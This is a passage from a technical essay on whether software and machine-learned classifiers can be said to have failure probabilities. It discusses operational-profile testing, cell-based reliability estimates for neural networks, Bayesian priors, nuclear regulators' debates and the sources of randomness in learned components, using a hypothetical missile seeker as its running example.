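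In the simplest method of this family, the tester draws inputs in the proportions expected in use and calculates the fraction of runs that fail. Farr, who worked on software for the US Navy's submarine-launched missiles, uses range as an example of an input. The tester divides it into four bands, the last of which starts at about 3,500 nautical miles. If a quarter of the ranges in use are likely to fall in that band, a quarter of the tests should too.

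Testers often choose difficult inputs on purpose, which makes the raw fraction of failures too high. Farr reports a correction by Brown and Lipow. They divide the inputs into regions and weight the results from each one:

$$\hat p=\sum_{j}\frac{F_j}{N_j}\,P_j$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of tests in region $j$, $F_j$ is the number that failed, and $P_j$ is the probability that an input in real use comes from that region. Suppose a classifier fails on 10 of 100 snowy test scenes and none of 100 clear ones. The raw failure rate is 0.05. If 10% of scenes in use are snowy, the weighted estimate is $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. If 60% are snowy, it is 0.06, and the tester can calculate this from the same test results.

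Littlewood wrote in 2000 that reliability models could not yet predict from tests in one environment how a program would perform in another. Weighting by region allows such predictions, but only if failures are equally likely throughout each region or the mix of inputs inside it stays the same. If the tests covered light snow and the new place has blizzards, the 10% figure for snow no longer applies. Farr thought it impossible to identify regions in which failures are uniform. He also warned that the region probabilities rest on subjective judgement and introduce many errors.

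### Dividing a neural network's inputs into cells

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues apply the weighted sum to neural networks and call the result the probability of misclassification per input.

The regions, called cells, are very small. The method relies on an earlier finding that, in real image datasets, two images with different correct labels are always at least a certain distance apart, measured by how much their pixel values differ. Every input in a small enough cell should therefore have the same correct label.

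They demonstrate the method on a problem that Siemens Mobility set. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the classifier must put it in one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

First they divide the square into a 250 by 250 grid of 62,500 cells. Each cell has sides of 0.004 because the closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart.

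Next they estimate how often an input falls in each cell. They use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over every data point and adds the bumps together to form a surface. They multiply the surface's height at the centre of each cell by the cell's area to get the cell's probability. To see how uncertain these estimates are, they repeat the calculation on resampled data.

Then they measure the failure rate inside each cell, which requires a correct label. If the labelled data points in the cell all share a label, they use that one. If the labels differ, they assume that the classifier always fails there. If the cell is empty, they run the classifier on random points from the cell and treat the majority answer as correct. They then draw random points from the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. Checking only that the classifier's answers agree would not be enough,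 because a classifier that answers "dog" to everything would pass that check.

Finally, they multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability and add up the results to get $\hat p$. They also combine the uncertainties into a variance $V$ and calculate a 97.5% upper confidence bound of $\hat p+1.96\sqrt{V}$.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the Siemens problem, two other sets of points in a square, and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour pictures).

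| Dataset | Error on test data | Failure rate with all cells weighted equally | Failure rate weighted by input distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Points, sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Points, dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 |

The last two columns show how much the input distribution matters. The classifier in the Siemens problem makes most of its mistakes near the class boundary, where inputs are also most common. Weighting therefore raises the rate from 0.0030 to 0.0049. On MNIST, it lowers the rate by about two thirds.

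For the Siemens problem, the paper reports an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper confidence bound of 0.004899. These figures are inconsistent, because a variance of 0.000004 means a standard deviation of 0.002, and the formula then gives an upper bound of about 0.0088. The published bound would be right if 0.000004 were the standard deviation instead of the variance. The other two sets of points have the same inconsistency.

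The gap between the first and last columns is a bigger worry. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data represent the input distribution. If so, the test error also estimates the failure rate, as they point out, and should be close to the cell-based estimate. Instead, the test error is almost four times that estimate for the Siemens problem and almost ten times for the sparse data. They take the low failure rates inside the cells as a sign that the classifier is robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its label.

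Another likely reason is the treatment of empty cells. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong answer wins the majority vote and is taken as correct, so the method records no failures there. This would also explain why the gap is largest for the sparse data, which probably leave the most cells empty, and smallest for the dense data. Similarly, if a seeker mislabels an entire type of scene and the assessors have no labelled examples of that type, they could count its errors as successes. Zhao and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that people may have to label inputs from such regions by hand.

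Images are harder to divide into cells because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. So Zhao and colleagues trained a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR10, and divided this smaller space into cells instead. They examined only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the CIFAR10 test took about 43 hours of computing. They didn't calculate a variance for either dataset, so the image results have no confidence level.

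A longer paper by an overlapping team, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), by Dong, Huang and colleagues, fills this gap. They choose images at random instead of taking the most probable cells, test small variations of each image, and calculate a weighted average with an upper bound. The bound includes only the uncertainty from sampling images. They assume the errors in estimating the input distribution and the failure rate around each image are negligible by comparison, which is hard to believe because the input distribution is the least certain part.

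Dong and colleagues also tried the method on two robots: a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise six objects, including a pipe and its own docking cage, and a real ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. For the underwater vehicle, they built a fault tree in which a misclassification can lead it too close to the equipment it is inspecting. A measured failure rate could replace the cautious value of 1 in such a tree. Training on deliberately altered images lowered the estimated failure rate of the underwater vehicle's classifier. On the ground vehicle, the same training cut a standard accuracy score from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that it may have made the classifier less reliable overall.

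Both papers state their assumptions. The calculation treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which Zhao and colleagues call hard to justify in practice. It also treats all inputs within a cell as equally likely, although real variations, such as changes in lighting, make some inputs more likely than others. Developers also usually collect training data with similar numbers of examples of each class, so the data may not represent the input distribution. This last problem is easier to solve than the others, because estimating the distribution requires only unlabelled images from the place of use.

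CUBICS uses much larger regions, dividing operating conditions into situations. People can observe how often such conditions occur, which they can't do for a cell of pixel values. But a large region is less likely to have a uniform failure rate, so choosing between the two methods partly means choosing which of Farr's two problems to face.

### Why tests cannot show very low rates

Even a perfectly known input distribution would not make every failure rate measurable. Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system that must have a failure probability of one in a billion over a 10-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. They also examined models that predict a program's reliability from its record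 of failures and repairs, and found that these did not reduce the testing time to a practical length. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion after also considering other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and the use of redundant parts. They found that combining all the evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but that these often fall several orders of magnitude short of the requirement.

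Computers have since become much faster, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. The main doubts then concern the simulator and the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000, on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini told a workshop that expensive analyses supporting claims of extremely improbable accidents often turn out to be wrong.

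None of this rules out measuring higher failure rates. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was originally required to have a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands. Littlewood explains in his 1996 essay that a review of the whole plant found one in 1,000 would be enough, a level he considered possible to demonstrate. A rate like the seeker's 0.004 is even easier to demonstrate, provided the test scenes come from the right distribution.

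### When the input distribution is unknown or unstable

The right distribution for a weapon may be unknown, but planners may still know enough to narrow it down. The seeker's failure rate equals the share of encounters that involve the 4 bad scene types. If planners are confident that this share is between 0.4% and 5%, they can put the rate between 0.004 and 0.05. They can then reject the seeker if the limit is 0.002 and accept it if the limit is 0.1, but they can't decide if the limit is 0.01. If they know nothing about the share, the rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

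Another difficulty is that the distribution can change over time. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure rate varies during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, which takes even more testing. The expected number of failures is still the sum of the rates for the individual trials, so anyone who can predict the changes can forecast it. Seasonal changes are fairly predictable. For less predictable changes, Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution during operation and adding a detector for sudden shifts. Such a detector could alert a commander that the scenes no longer resemble those in the tests, but only after the seeker has started to encounter the new scenes.

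The input-stream argument is weakest when an enemy chooses the inputs. Suppose the enemy knows the 4 bad scene types and can create them in 30% of encounters, while the other encounters follow the original distribution. The failure rate is then $0.3+0.7\times0.004$, or about 0.30. The calculation is still valid, but the 30% depends on the enemy's decisions, and the enemy has good reason to raise it once the trick succeeds. Littlewood's argument relies on natural variation in the environment, whose frequencies a tester can observe and expect to continue.

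The assessor can use the worst case, a failure rate of 1 if the enemy can always create a bad scene, or judge how likely the enemy is to try and to succeed. That judgement can also be a probability, but nobody has measured it as a frequency. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini write that if they rewrote the 1993 paper, the main change would probably be more emphasis on confidence and on uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge. They would express that uncertainty as a probability too.

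## The case that a failure probability is a degree of belief

The third answer to the puzzle is that every failure probability is a judgement, like a planner's estimate of how likely an enemy is to exploit the 4 bad scene types. A long series of tests changes what a reasonable person should expect, but the resulting probability still describes that expectation.

In *The failure rate of software*, Singpurwalla (1995) argues that talking about the failure rate of a piece of software generally makes no mathematical sense. He adds that even when it does, the rate is personal and exists only in the engineer's mind.

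His first claim depends on how reliability theory defines a failure rate. It is the probability that an item that has worked until now will fail in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval. This definition works only if the probability of failure is spread smoothly over time, and for software it often isn't. The program that cannot handle 29 February is certain to fail at one known moment. As the interval around that moment shrinks, the probability stays at 1, so the rate grows without limit. A program without flaws doesn't meet the condition either, because all the probability is on its never failing. Singpurwalla therefore wants models with point masses, which are lumps of probability on single values.

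This does little to undermine the seeker's 0.004, which is a share of trials and doesn't involve time. The claim that the number is personal is a bigger challenge. Real assessors never fully know both the failure region and the input distribution, so any number they use depends on their evidence. Two assessors with different evidence can reasonably give different numbers for the same seeker.

Singpurwalla also points out that a personal reliability figure depends on both the length of the mission and the date of the assessment. In March, an engineer might give a seeker a 90% chance of getting through a 20-minute flight. In June, after a series of successful tests, the engineer might give it a 99% chance, even though its weights haven't changed. Someone who believes in a physical rate would say that the engineer's estimate of it improved, but Singpurwalla holds that no such rate exists outside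 the engineer's mind.

### Trials whose order does not matter

If failure rates exist only in people's minds, the Bernoulli process seems an odd model, since it assumes a fixed rate $p$ that nobody knows. Bruno de Finetti solved this in the 1930s by starting from exchangeability, a judgement that doesn't involve a rate. An assessor regards trials as exchangeable if the probability of a series of results depends only on the number of failures, not their order. If one of three trials fails, for example, the assessor thinks it equally likely to be the first, second or third.

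De Finetti proved that anyone who makes this judgement about a series that could continue for ever must reason as if the trials had a constant but unknown failure rate. For a particular sequence of $n$ trials with $k$ failures, the assessor's probability is

$$\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,\pi(p)\,dp$$

Here $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability of that sequence in a Bernoulli process with rate $p$, and $\pi(p)$ describes how strongly the assessor believes in each rate. The integral averages this probability over all the rates, weighted by $\pi(p)$. The assessor can think of $p$ as the share of failures in an endless series of trials without believing it is a physical property of the seeker.

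An assessor who considers trials exchangeable usually does not consider them independent. A failure makes further failures seem more likely, including failures in other copies of the same seeker. If the assessor considered the trials independent, as only someone who already knew $p$ would, no test result could change what they expected from the next trial.

The judgement that order is irrelevant is sometimes unreasonable. Nobody who knows about the 16-bit counter would make it about the counter's runs. If the first half of a test series is run in summer and the second half in winter, an assessor who suspects that snow causes failures will expect more of them in the second half. They might still treat the trials within each season as exchangeable.

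The series must also be able to continue forever. Suppose the seeker fails on 4 of its 1,000 scene types, and a tester shows it each type exactly once, in random order. Every order of results is equally likely, but if the first 996 trials succeed, the last 4 are certain to fail, which no constant failure rate would produce.

### What 748 trials without a failure are worth

Suppose an assessor knows nothing about a seeker and considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Statisticians call this starting belief a uniform prior. The seeker then completes $n$ trials without a failure. Bayes's rule tells the assessor to multiply the belief in each rate by the probability that a seeker with that rate would produce this record, which is $(1-p)^n$. After rescaling so that the total is 1, the belief in each rate is $(n+1)(1-p)^n$. The probability that the next trial fails is the average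 of $p$ under this new belief:

$$\int_0^1 p\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

Before any tests, this gives 1/2. After 748 trials without a failure, it gives 1/750, or about 0.0013.

This number is the assessor's probability that the seeker will fail the next trial, averaged over all the failure rates the seeker might have. It does not mean that the seeker fails on 0.13% of scenes. The invented seeker fails on 0.4% of them, and it has just under a 5% chance of passing 748 trials in a row. An assessor who saw that happen and reasoned correctly would still give a probability of 0.0013, a third of the true frequency, because the test series was lucky.

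The same calculation gives a probability of about 95% that the rate is below 0.004. The rule for failure-free testing gives the same figure as a confidence level, but here the prior makes it the probability that the claim is true.

However, a uniform prior is a strange belief to have about a finished product, because it gives even odds that the classifier is wrong more often than right. Another assessor might have worked on similar seekers that failed about once in a hundred scenes, and might give this experience as much weight as 10 failures in 1,000 trials of the new seeker. After $n$ trials with $k$ failures, this assessor's probability that the next trial fails is $(10+k)/(1000+n)$, compared with $(1+k)/(2+n)$ under the uniform prior.

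| Test record | Uniform prior | Prior from similar seekers |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 748 trials, no failures | 0.0013 | 0.0057 |
| 10,000 trials, no failures | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 trials, 40 failures | 0.0041 | 0.0045 |

The common claim that evidence eventually brings assessors together holds when there are 40 failures. When there are none, both numbers fall towards zero, but the ratio between them grows from about 4 after 748 trials to 9 after 10,000. Successful trials rule out high rates but provide little information about which of the very low rates is correct, so the choice of prior matters most for components that never fail a test.

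### How nuclear regulators handled the dispute

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of many failures to estimate how likely a serious accident is. As plants replaced analogue controls with digital ones, analysts had to decide whether to assign the software a failure probability too.

*Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, describes a controversy among software engineers over whether software fails, whether it fails randomly and whether it has a failure rate. The committee spent much of its effort on this question. Some engineers told it that software cannot "fail" because nothing in it changes physically when it gives a wrong result.

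The committee did not settle the controversy, but considered what an analyst could do in practice. One option was to give up probabilistic risk assessment, but the committee thought that doing so was impractical. Another was to leave the software out of the fault tree, which has the same effect as assuming that it never fails. An analyst could also set the probability of software failure to 1, or estimate it from random tests and expert judgement. The committee concluded that analysts can use a software failure probability to see how much digital systems contribute to the overall risk, and that including software failures is better than ignoring them. It recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) require analysts to include them.

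The National Research Council committee based its reasoning on degrees of belief. Many events in a nuclear risk assessment are so rare that few or no data exist on how often they happen, so analysts already used expert judgement for them. The committee quoted the engineer George Apostolakis, who wrote that "probability is a measure of belief". It concluded that assigning a probability to software failure is not substantially different from assigning one to many other rare events. One member, the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, did not agree with that conclusion.

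The question came up again a decade later. An advisory subcommittee recommended that the NRC investigate the philosophical basis for treating software failures probabilistically, and in 2008 the agency asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to hold a workshop of software and risk experts. The experts agreed that software failure "is basically a deterministic process", and that people use probability to describe it because they know too little to account for all the variables involved. They also agreed that software fails, that its failure rates and probabilities are meaningful, and that analysts can include them in reliability models.

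This statement attributes the probability to what people don't know, as Singpurwalla would. But the NRC report that quotes it also describes the probability of software failure as a function of the remaining defects and the input distribution, which is the input-stream view. Analysts can hold both views, because the defects and inputs determine a failure frequency, and an analyst's probability expresses what the analyst expects that frequency to be.

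Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach*, then applied the idea to a control system that must shut down a test reactor in Idaho when the cooling of an experiment goes wrong. They used the reactor's risk assessment to list the combinations of faults that would require a shutdown, and drew 10,000 cases in proportion to how likely they were. A computer model of the cooling loop turned each case into sensor signals, which they fed to the system. None of the cases triggered a software defect. They estimated the failure probability with a "non-informative" prior, one meant to add as little as possible to the test results. A uniform prior would give about 1 in 10,000.

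In one case, though, the shutdown signal never came. The NRC's *Minutes of the ACRS DI&C Subcommittee Meeting* (2015) record that the testers repeated this case about 100 times without reproducing the failure, and the final report attributes the failure to the test equipment. That is reasonable, since a software flaw would normally cause the failure again under the same conditions. But with a uniform prior, counting this case as a failure would have doubled the result, so even this number depended on a judgement about one event.

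The workshop did not persuade everyone. At the same meeting, in November 2014, several of the NRC's advisers objected that its definition of software failure did not seem to account for software being deterministic. NRC staff said that a reliability number can provide insight but is not enough to show that a system is safe. They continued to rely on design rules such as redundancy and independence.

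### Believing that a program is perfect

All the priors so far spread belief smoothly over the possible rates, so none of them gives any weight to a rate of exactly zero. That may be too pessimistic for a simple program. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, calls software perfect if it will never fail in a particular operating environment. He argues that simple enough software can be perfect, but nobody can be certain that it is, so an assessor should give perfection a probability.

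Suppose an assessor gives a program a 10% chance of being perfect and spreads the other 90% evenly over all failure rates. After 748 trials without a failure, the probability of perfection rises to about 99%. The chance of another 10,000 trials without a failure is then also about 99%, whereas it would be about 7% if the assessor had started with the uniform prior alone.

The assessor should be suspicious of that result. It is so high because the even spread puts almost no belief on very small rates, and 748 successes rule out the large ones. If the assessor instead puts the other 90% on a rate of 1 in 100,000, the tests barely distinguish that rate from zero, and the probability of perfection stays at about 10%. Strong belief in perfection therefore needs other evidence. Besides testing, Zhao considers formal proof and the quality of the development process. Even proof leaves some doubt,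 because the proving tool or the specification may contain a mistake. He also considers "quasi-perfection", in which the failure rate is tiny but need not be zero.

An image classifier is unlikely to be perfect. Developers of safety-critical software usually correct any failure they find and start testing again, so the version they release has not failed in its final round of tests. Developers of classifiers usually release them with known errors. All five classifiers that Zhao, Huang and their colleagues tested made mistakes on their test data. If the test data belong to the intended use, one mistake reduces the probability of perfection to zero. A classifier could still be perfect in a narrower environment, as the invented seeker would be in a place where its 4 bad scene types never occur. But with real images, nobody has a list of the bad scenes or a specification that would support a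 proof of perfection.

Perfection may be more useful for a simple device that monitors the classifier. *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems*, an NRC draft report from 2011, describes a method by Littlewood and Rushby for a complex system backed up by a simple one. Two such systems often fail on the same inputs, so an engineer can't multiply their failure rates to find how often both fail. But whether the simple system is perfect does not depend on which input arrives. The engineer can therefore multiply the complex system's failure rate by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, using the worst-case assumption that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes this calculation as pure arithmetic.

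For example, suppose a seeker must not arm outside a marked area. If its main software would arm it there in 0.004 of trials, and the assessor gives a simple position check a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail in a trial is at most 0.00004. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the assessor's doubts about the two systems are unrelated. If both might rely on the same incorrect map, the assessor would need to add a probability for that. The position check also can't prevent the seeker from mistaking a bus for a truck inside the area. A monitor that could do that would have to recognise vehicles, so it would be about as hard to prove perfect as the classifier.

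### Coins, dice and deterministic chance

People give probabilities to many other deterministic processes. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Papadopoulos (2015) uses dice to answer the argument that software can't have a reliability because the same inputs always produce the same output. He says that anyone who knew everything about a die and its surroundings could predict how it would land, but we still use probability because it is often the best way to reason about a complicated deterministic process, and sometimes the only one. Ladkin and colleagues also distinguish determinism from predictability.

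This refutes the claim that determinism rules out probability. But almost everyone who tosses a coin gets about half heads, and a classifier may lack this kind of consistency. Mathematicians explain the coin's consistency with the method of arbitrary functions, which Henri Poincaré helped to develop. Suppose a coin leaves the hand at 2.4 metres per second, spinning 38 times a second. It stays in the air for about half a second and turns about 18.6 times. Changing the spin by less than 3% is enough to add or remove half a turn, which changes the result.

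Coin throws that give heads and those that give tails form narrow alternating bands on a graph of launch speed against spin. A person's throws vary enough to cover several bands, and about half of them give heads. Someone who throws harder covers different bands but gets nearly the same proportion. This holds for almost any smooth distribution of throws, which is why the approach is called the method of arbitrary functions. In *The Probability of Heads* (1986), Joseph Keller showed for an idealised coin that the probability of heads approaches one half as the throws become more vigorous.

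A classifier's failures can be arranged very differently from a coin's heads and tails. Finelli, whose work the National Research Council mentions, called failure regions "error crystals". If a region covers every snowy scene of a certain kind, small changes to one of those images do not move it out of the region. A person can toss a coin again in nearly the same way and get the other side, but the seeker will fail every time it sees one of its 4 bad scene types. Its failure rate also rises and falls with the share of bad scenes, whereas a change in how people toss a coin barely affects the share of heads.

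The coin is a better comparison for inputs near the boundary between two labels. As a seeker approaches a truck, slight changes in angle and camera noise may switch the label from frame to frame. If right and wrong labels are mixed finely enough, the share of wrong labels may be nearly the same for many kinds of noise. Testers would have to show this for each type of scene, and they would need separate evidence of how often that type occurs.

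Philosophers disagree about whether even the coin's probability of one half is a fact about the world. David Lewis held that in a deterministic world every real chance is 0 or 1, because the past and the laws of nature settle the outcome. On this view, one half is only a reasonable degree of belief. Jonathan Schaffer defended a similar position in *Deterministic Chance?* (2007), while Luke Glynn argued in *Deterministic Chance* (2010) that chances between 0 and 1 can exist even if the underlying physics is deterministic. One reason to call the coin's probability objective is that it hardly depends on who tosses the coin or what they know. The case for calling a classifier's failure rate objective is weaker, because the rate can be an objective frequency only for one stated mix of scenes.

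### Whether anyone can audit a belief

A regulator can check a test record, but can't check whether an engineer's stated belief is sincere or well founded. A manufacturer that wants approval has a reason to choose an optimistic prior. Even honest experts tend to be overconfident, as the National Research Council notes. In 2014, the NRC's advisers questioned a plan to estimate software failure probabilities by asking experts how development practices affect the number of flaws. They worried that the experts would be biased and that a number of flaws would be hard to convert into a failure rate.

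The usual reply is that an assessor can write down the belief and the evidence for it, and anyone who disagrees can repeat the calculation with a different prior. The NRC's 2011 draft describes a plan to combine the test results with a prior based on expert opinion, then repeat the calculation with a non-informative prior and compare the results. If both results were acceptable, the experts' opinions would matter little, but if only the first was, the regulator would know that approval depended on those opinions.

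Regulators can also ask for less. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who states a claim about a failure probability and their confidence in it. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that a seeker's failure rate is no higher than 0.001 and says nothing more. A cautious regulator can assume that the rate is exactly 0.001 if the expert is right and 1 if not. The probability of failure on the next trial is then $0.99\times0.001+0.01\times1$, or about 0.011. This is about 11 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Zhao uses the same kind of caution with test results, asking the expert for only part of a prior and completing it in the least favourable way.

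These methods show how much a conclusion depends on belief, but they can't show that the belief is correct. A regulator could check an expert's past predictions against what happened. This works well for failure rates near 1 in 100, because failures soon appear. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, an expert could be wrong by a factor of ten for an entire career without any record to reveal it.

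## Whether learning from data makes the failures random

The three answers apply to any software, whether programmers wrote it or an algorithm fitted it to data. Some engineers argue that this difference matters because learning from a sample of data makes a component's errors random, so the component has a failure probability much as a valve or a pump does.

Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that a learned component has a failure probability because its parameters come from a sample of data. A different sample would have produced different parameters, so they treat the parameters, and the decisions that depend on them, as random. They call this a key difference from ordinary software, which engineers treat as having only systematic errors. In their view, the component's failure probability should count toward the limit that a safety standard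 sets for random failures. At level 1 of IEC 61508, that limit is 0.1 per demand, and they suggest allotting 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the AI algorithm.

Delseny and colleagues define a random error as one that varies when someone repeats a measurement, and a systematic error as one that stays the same. They state that all machine-learning models are "stochastic by nature" and therefore have random errors as well as systematic ones. They conclude that current software standards do not fit learned software, and that its specification should include an acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware. They warn that this part of their white paper is work in progress and may contain inaccuracies.

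They define errors that repeat as systematic, so a frozen classifier's errors are systematic. Their evidence for random errors is variance, the statistical term for how much a model changes when its training data change slightly. Observing variance requires training another model rather than running the same frozen one again.

Pai, as described earlier, calls a frozen model's errors systematic and still gives it a failure probability. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the main safety standard for car electronics, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) find that learned components can have new kinds of faults, such as a flaw in the training set, but fail as other software does, by giving a wrong output for some input. They conclude that the standard's existing advice on analysing failures still applies. They also accept that a learned component has an error rate and will fail from time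 to time.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "random". IEC 61508 classifies failures by cause, so failures from wear are random and failures from design flaws are systematic. Delseny and colleagues classify errors by whether they repeat. The two tests can give different results for a race condition, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* gives as an example of a systematic failure. A program with this bug may fail on one run and succeed on the next with the same input, but only a design change will fix it. A frozen classifier's errors are systematic by both tests.

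### What the training sample contributes

Braband and Schäbe illustrate their argument with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measured number. The numbers for each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The system answers "left" if the number is no higher than a threshold $z$. If calling a left object "right" is dangerous, the probability of a dangerous error on a left object is

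$$\alpha = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{z-m_L}{\sigma_L}\right)$$

Here $m_L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the left group, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

The first calculation of $\alpha$ assumes that the designers know the mean and standard deviation exactly. The system hasn't learned anything at this stage, but $\alpha$ is above zero because some left objects have numbers above the threshold. This failure probability comes from the objects that arrive, so it would exist even if a programmer had chosen the threshold by hand.

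Learning affects the calculation when the designers have to estimate the mean and standard deviation from examples. Braband and Schäbe replace each estimate with a pessimistic limit that has a probability $\gamma$ of not being pessimistic enough. The total is then $\alpha+2\gamma$, which they fit into the AI's share of 0.05 by setting $\alpha$ to 0.025 and $\gamma$ to 0.0125. They note that $\gamma$ is a Bayesian probability, not a frequency, so half of the AI's share is a limit on how often dangerous inputs arrive and the other half is a degree of belief about the estimates.

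The second half reflects limited evidence. If the designers knew the mean and standard deviation exactly, a threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the mean would keep $\alpha$ at 0.025. If they have to estimate both from 100 examples, their method requires a threshold about 2.6 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean. With 10 examples, it requires about 4.8. This isn't special to learning, since engineers would also need a wide margin for a valve if they had tested only 10 of them.

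The training sample creates a probability distribution over the models that developers might have trained. Suppose a measurement has a mean of 0 for left objects and 4 for right objects, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Training sets the threshold halfway between the averages of 10 left and 10 right examples. The ideal threshold is 2, which gives a dangerous error on 2.3% of left objects. Thresholds from different samples typically differ from 2 by about 0.22. The dangerous error rate is 3.8% at a threshold of 1.78 and 1.3% at 2.22.

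The failure rate averaged over all possible training samples is about 2.5%, which is the right forecast before training. But if training produces a threshold of 1.78 and the developers freeze it, the fielded system's failure rate is 3.8%, and it will always mislabel a left object that measures 1.9.

Training a neural network adds another element of chance, because it usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Salay and colleagues point out that the same training set can therefore produce different models. This is also variation between models, and it ends when the developers choose one and freeze it.

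Learning theory offers guarantees about this kind of variation. Delseny and colleagues describe generalisation bounds, which limit how far a model's error rate on new inputs will exceed its error rate on the training data, with high probability over the choice of training data. They add that for deep networks most of the older bounds are too loose to explain why the networks perform well. An acceptance test avoids this problem because the testers draw new inputs after the developers have frozen the weights, so the result describes the fielded model regardless of how its training went.

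The left-and-right example also contains an exception to the rule that a repeated input always repeats the failure. Objects from either group can measure 1.9. The system gives them all the same answer, which is right for one group and wrong for the other. Similarly, a distant bus and a distant truck might produce exactly the same few pixels. Delseny and colleagues call the lowest error rate that any model could achieve the Bayes risk. In the example it is 2.3% if the two groups are equally common. The formula for the failure rate assumes one correct answer per input, so for an ambiguous input an engineer must replace the formula's 0 or 1 with the fraction of the time that the output is wrong. These failures occur because the sensor supplies too little information, so a hand-written program with the same sensor would have the same problem.

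### Chance while the component runs

Some models are designed to choose their outputs at random. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and often draws one according to those probabilities. If a classifier chose labels the same way, and gave an image of a truck a probability of 0.9 for "truck" and 0.1 for "bus", it would mislabel that image one time in ten. Such a classifier would have a failure probability on a single input, unlike the seeker in the earlier example.

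*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional safety standards* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) notes that a component's behaviour becomes much less deterministic if its predictions use stochastic logic. Defences against attack can also introduce randomness. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report TR 5469, mentions defences that randomly resize or pad each image before the network receives it.

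Designers can remove the randomness from a classifier by always taking the label with the highest score. If they keep it, a tester can still replay a run exactly by recording the seed and treating it as part of the input, because most random number generators are deterministic programs that start from a seed.

The results of arithmetic can vary unintentionally between runs. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. In a common 16-bit number format, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048. Adding 1 to 2048 twice therefore gives 2048, but adding 1 + 1 first and then 2048 gives 2050. Parallel processors split a long sum into parts and may combine them in whatever order they finish. A server that processes inputs in batches may also change the order when the batch size changes. The same image can then get slightly different scores on two runs.

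The label changes only if the top two scores are almost equal, so this rarely matters for a clear image. Small differences can grow when outputs affect later inputs. If a language model picks one different word, everything after it may change, and if a controller moves a fin slightly differently, the next camera frame will be different too. Timing differences have a similar effect if a busy processor skips a frame. Delseny and colleagues list floating-point arithmetic and response times among the concerns that their white paper does not address. Engineers can fix the order of additions, though this often slows the computation. Since a design change removes the variation, any failure the variation causes is systematic under IEC 61508, like a failure from a race condition.

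Physical faults are random in the standard's sense. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a single event upset, in which radiation disturbs an electronic component and may flip a bit in memory. The effect depends on which bit flips. If a 32-bit weight has the value 0.5, flipping its last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about $1.7\times10^{38}$. Ordinary programs suffer the same faults because they run on the same kind of hardware. Salay and colleagues likewise consider a random change in a neuron's connections during operation to be a conventional fault that only appears to be specific to neural networks.

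One protection in TR 5469 is to calculate the output three times and take a majority vote. This corrects a passing disturbance in one calculation. It doesn't help when a classifier mistakes a snowy bus for a truck, because all three calculations give "truck". It also fails if a flipped bit is in a stored weight that all three calculations use. The component then computes a different fixed function, with its own repeatable errors, until someone reloads the weights. The disturbance and the flipped bit are both hardware faults, so they belong in the hardware's half of Braband and Schäbe's budget and don't justify a separate share for the algorithm.

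### What sets learned components apart

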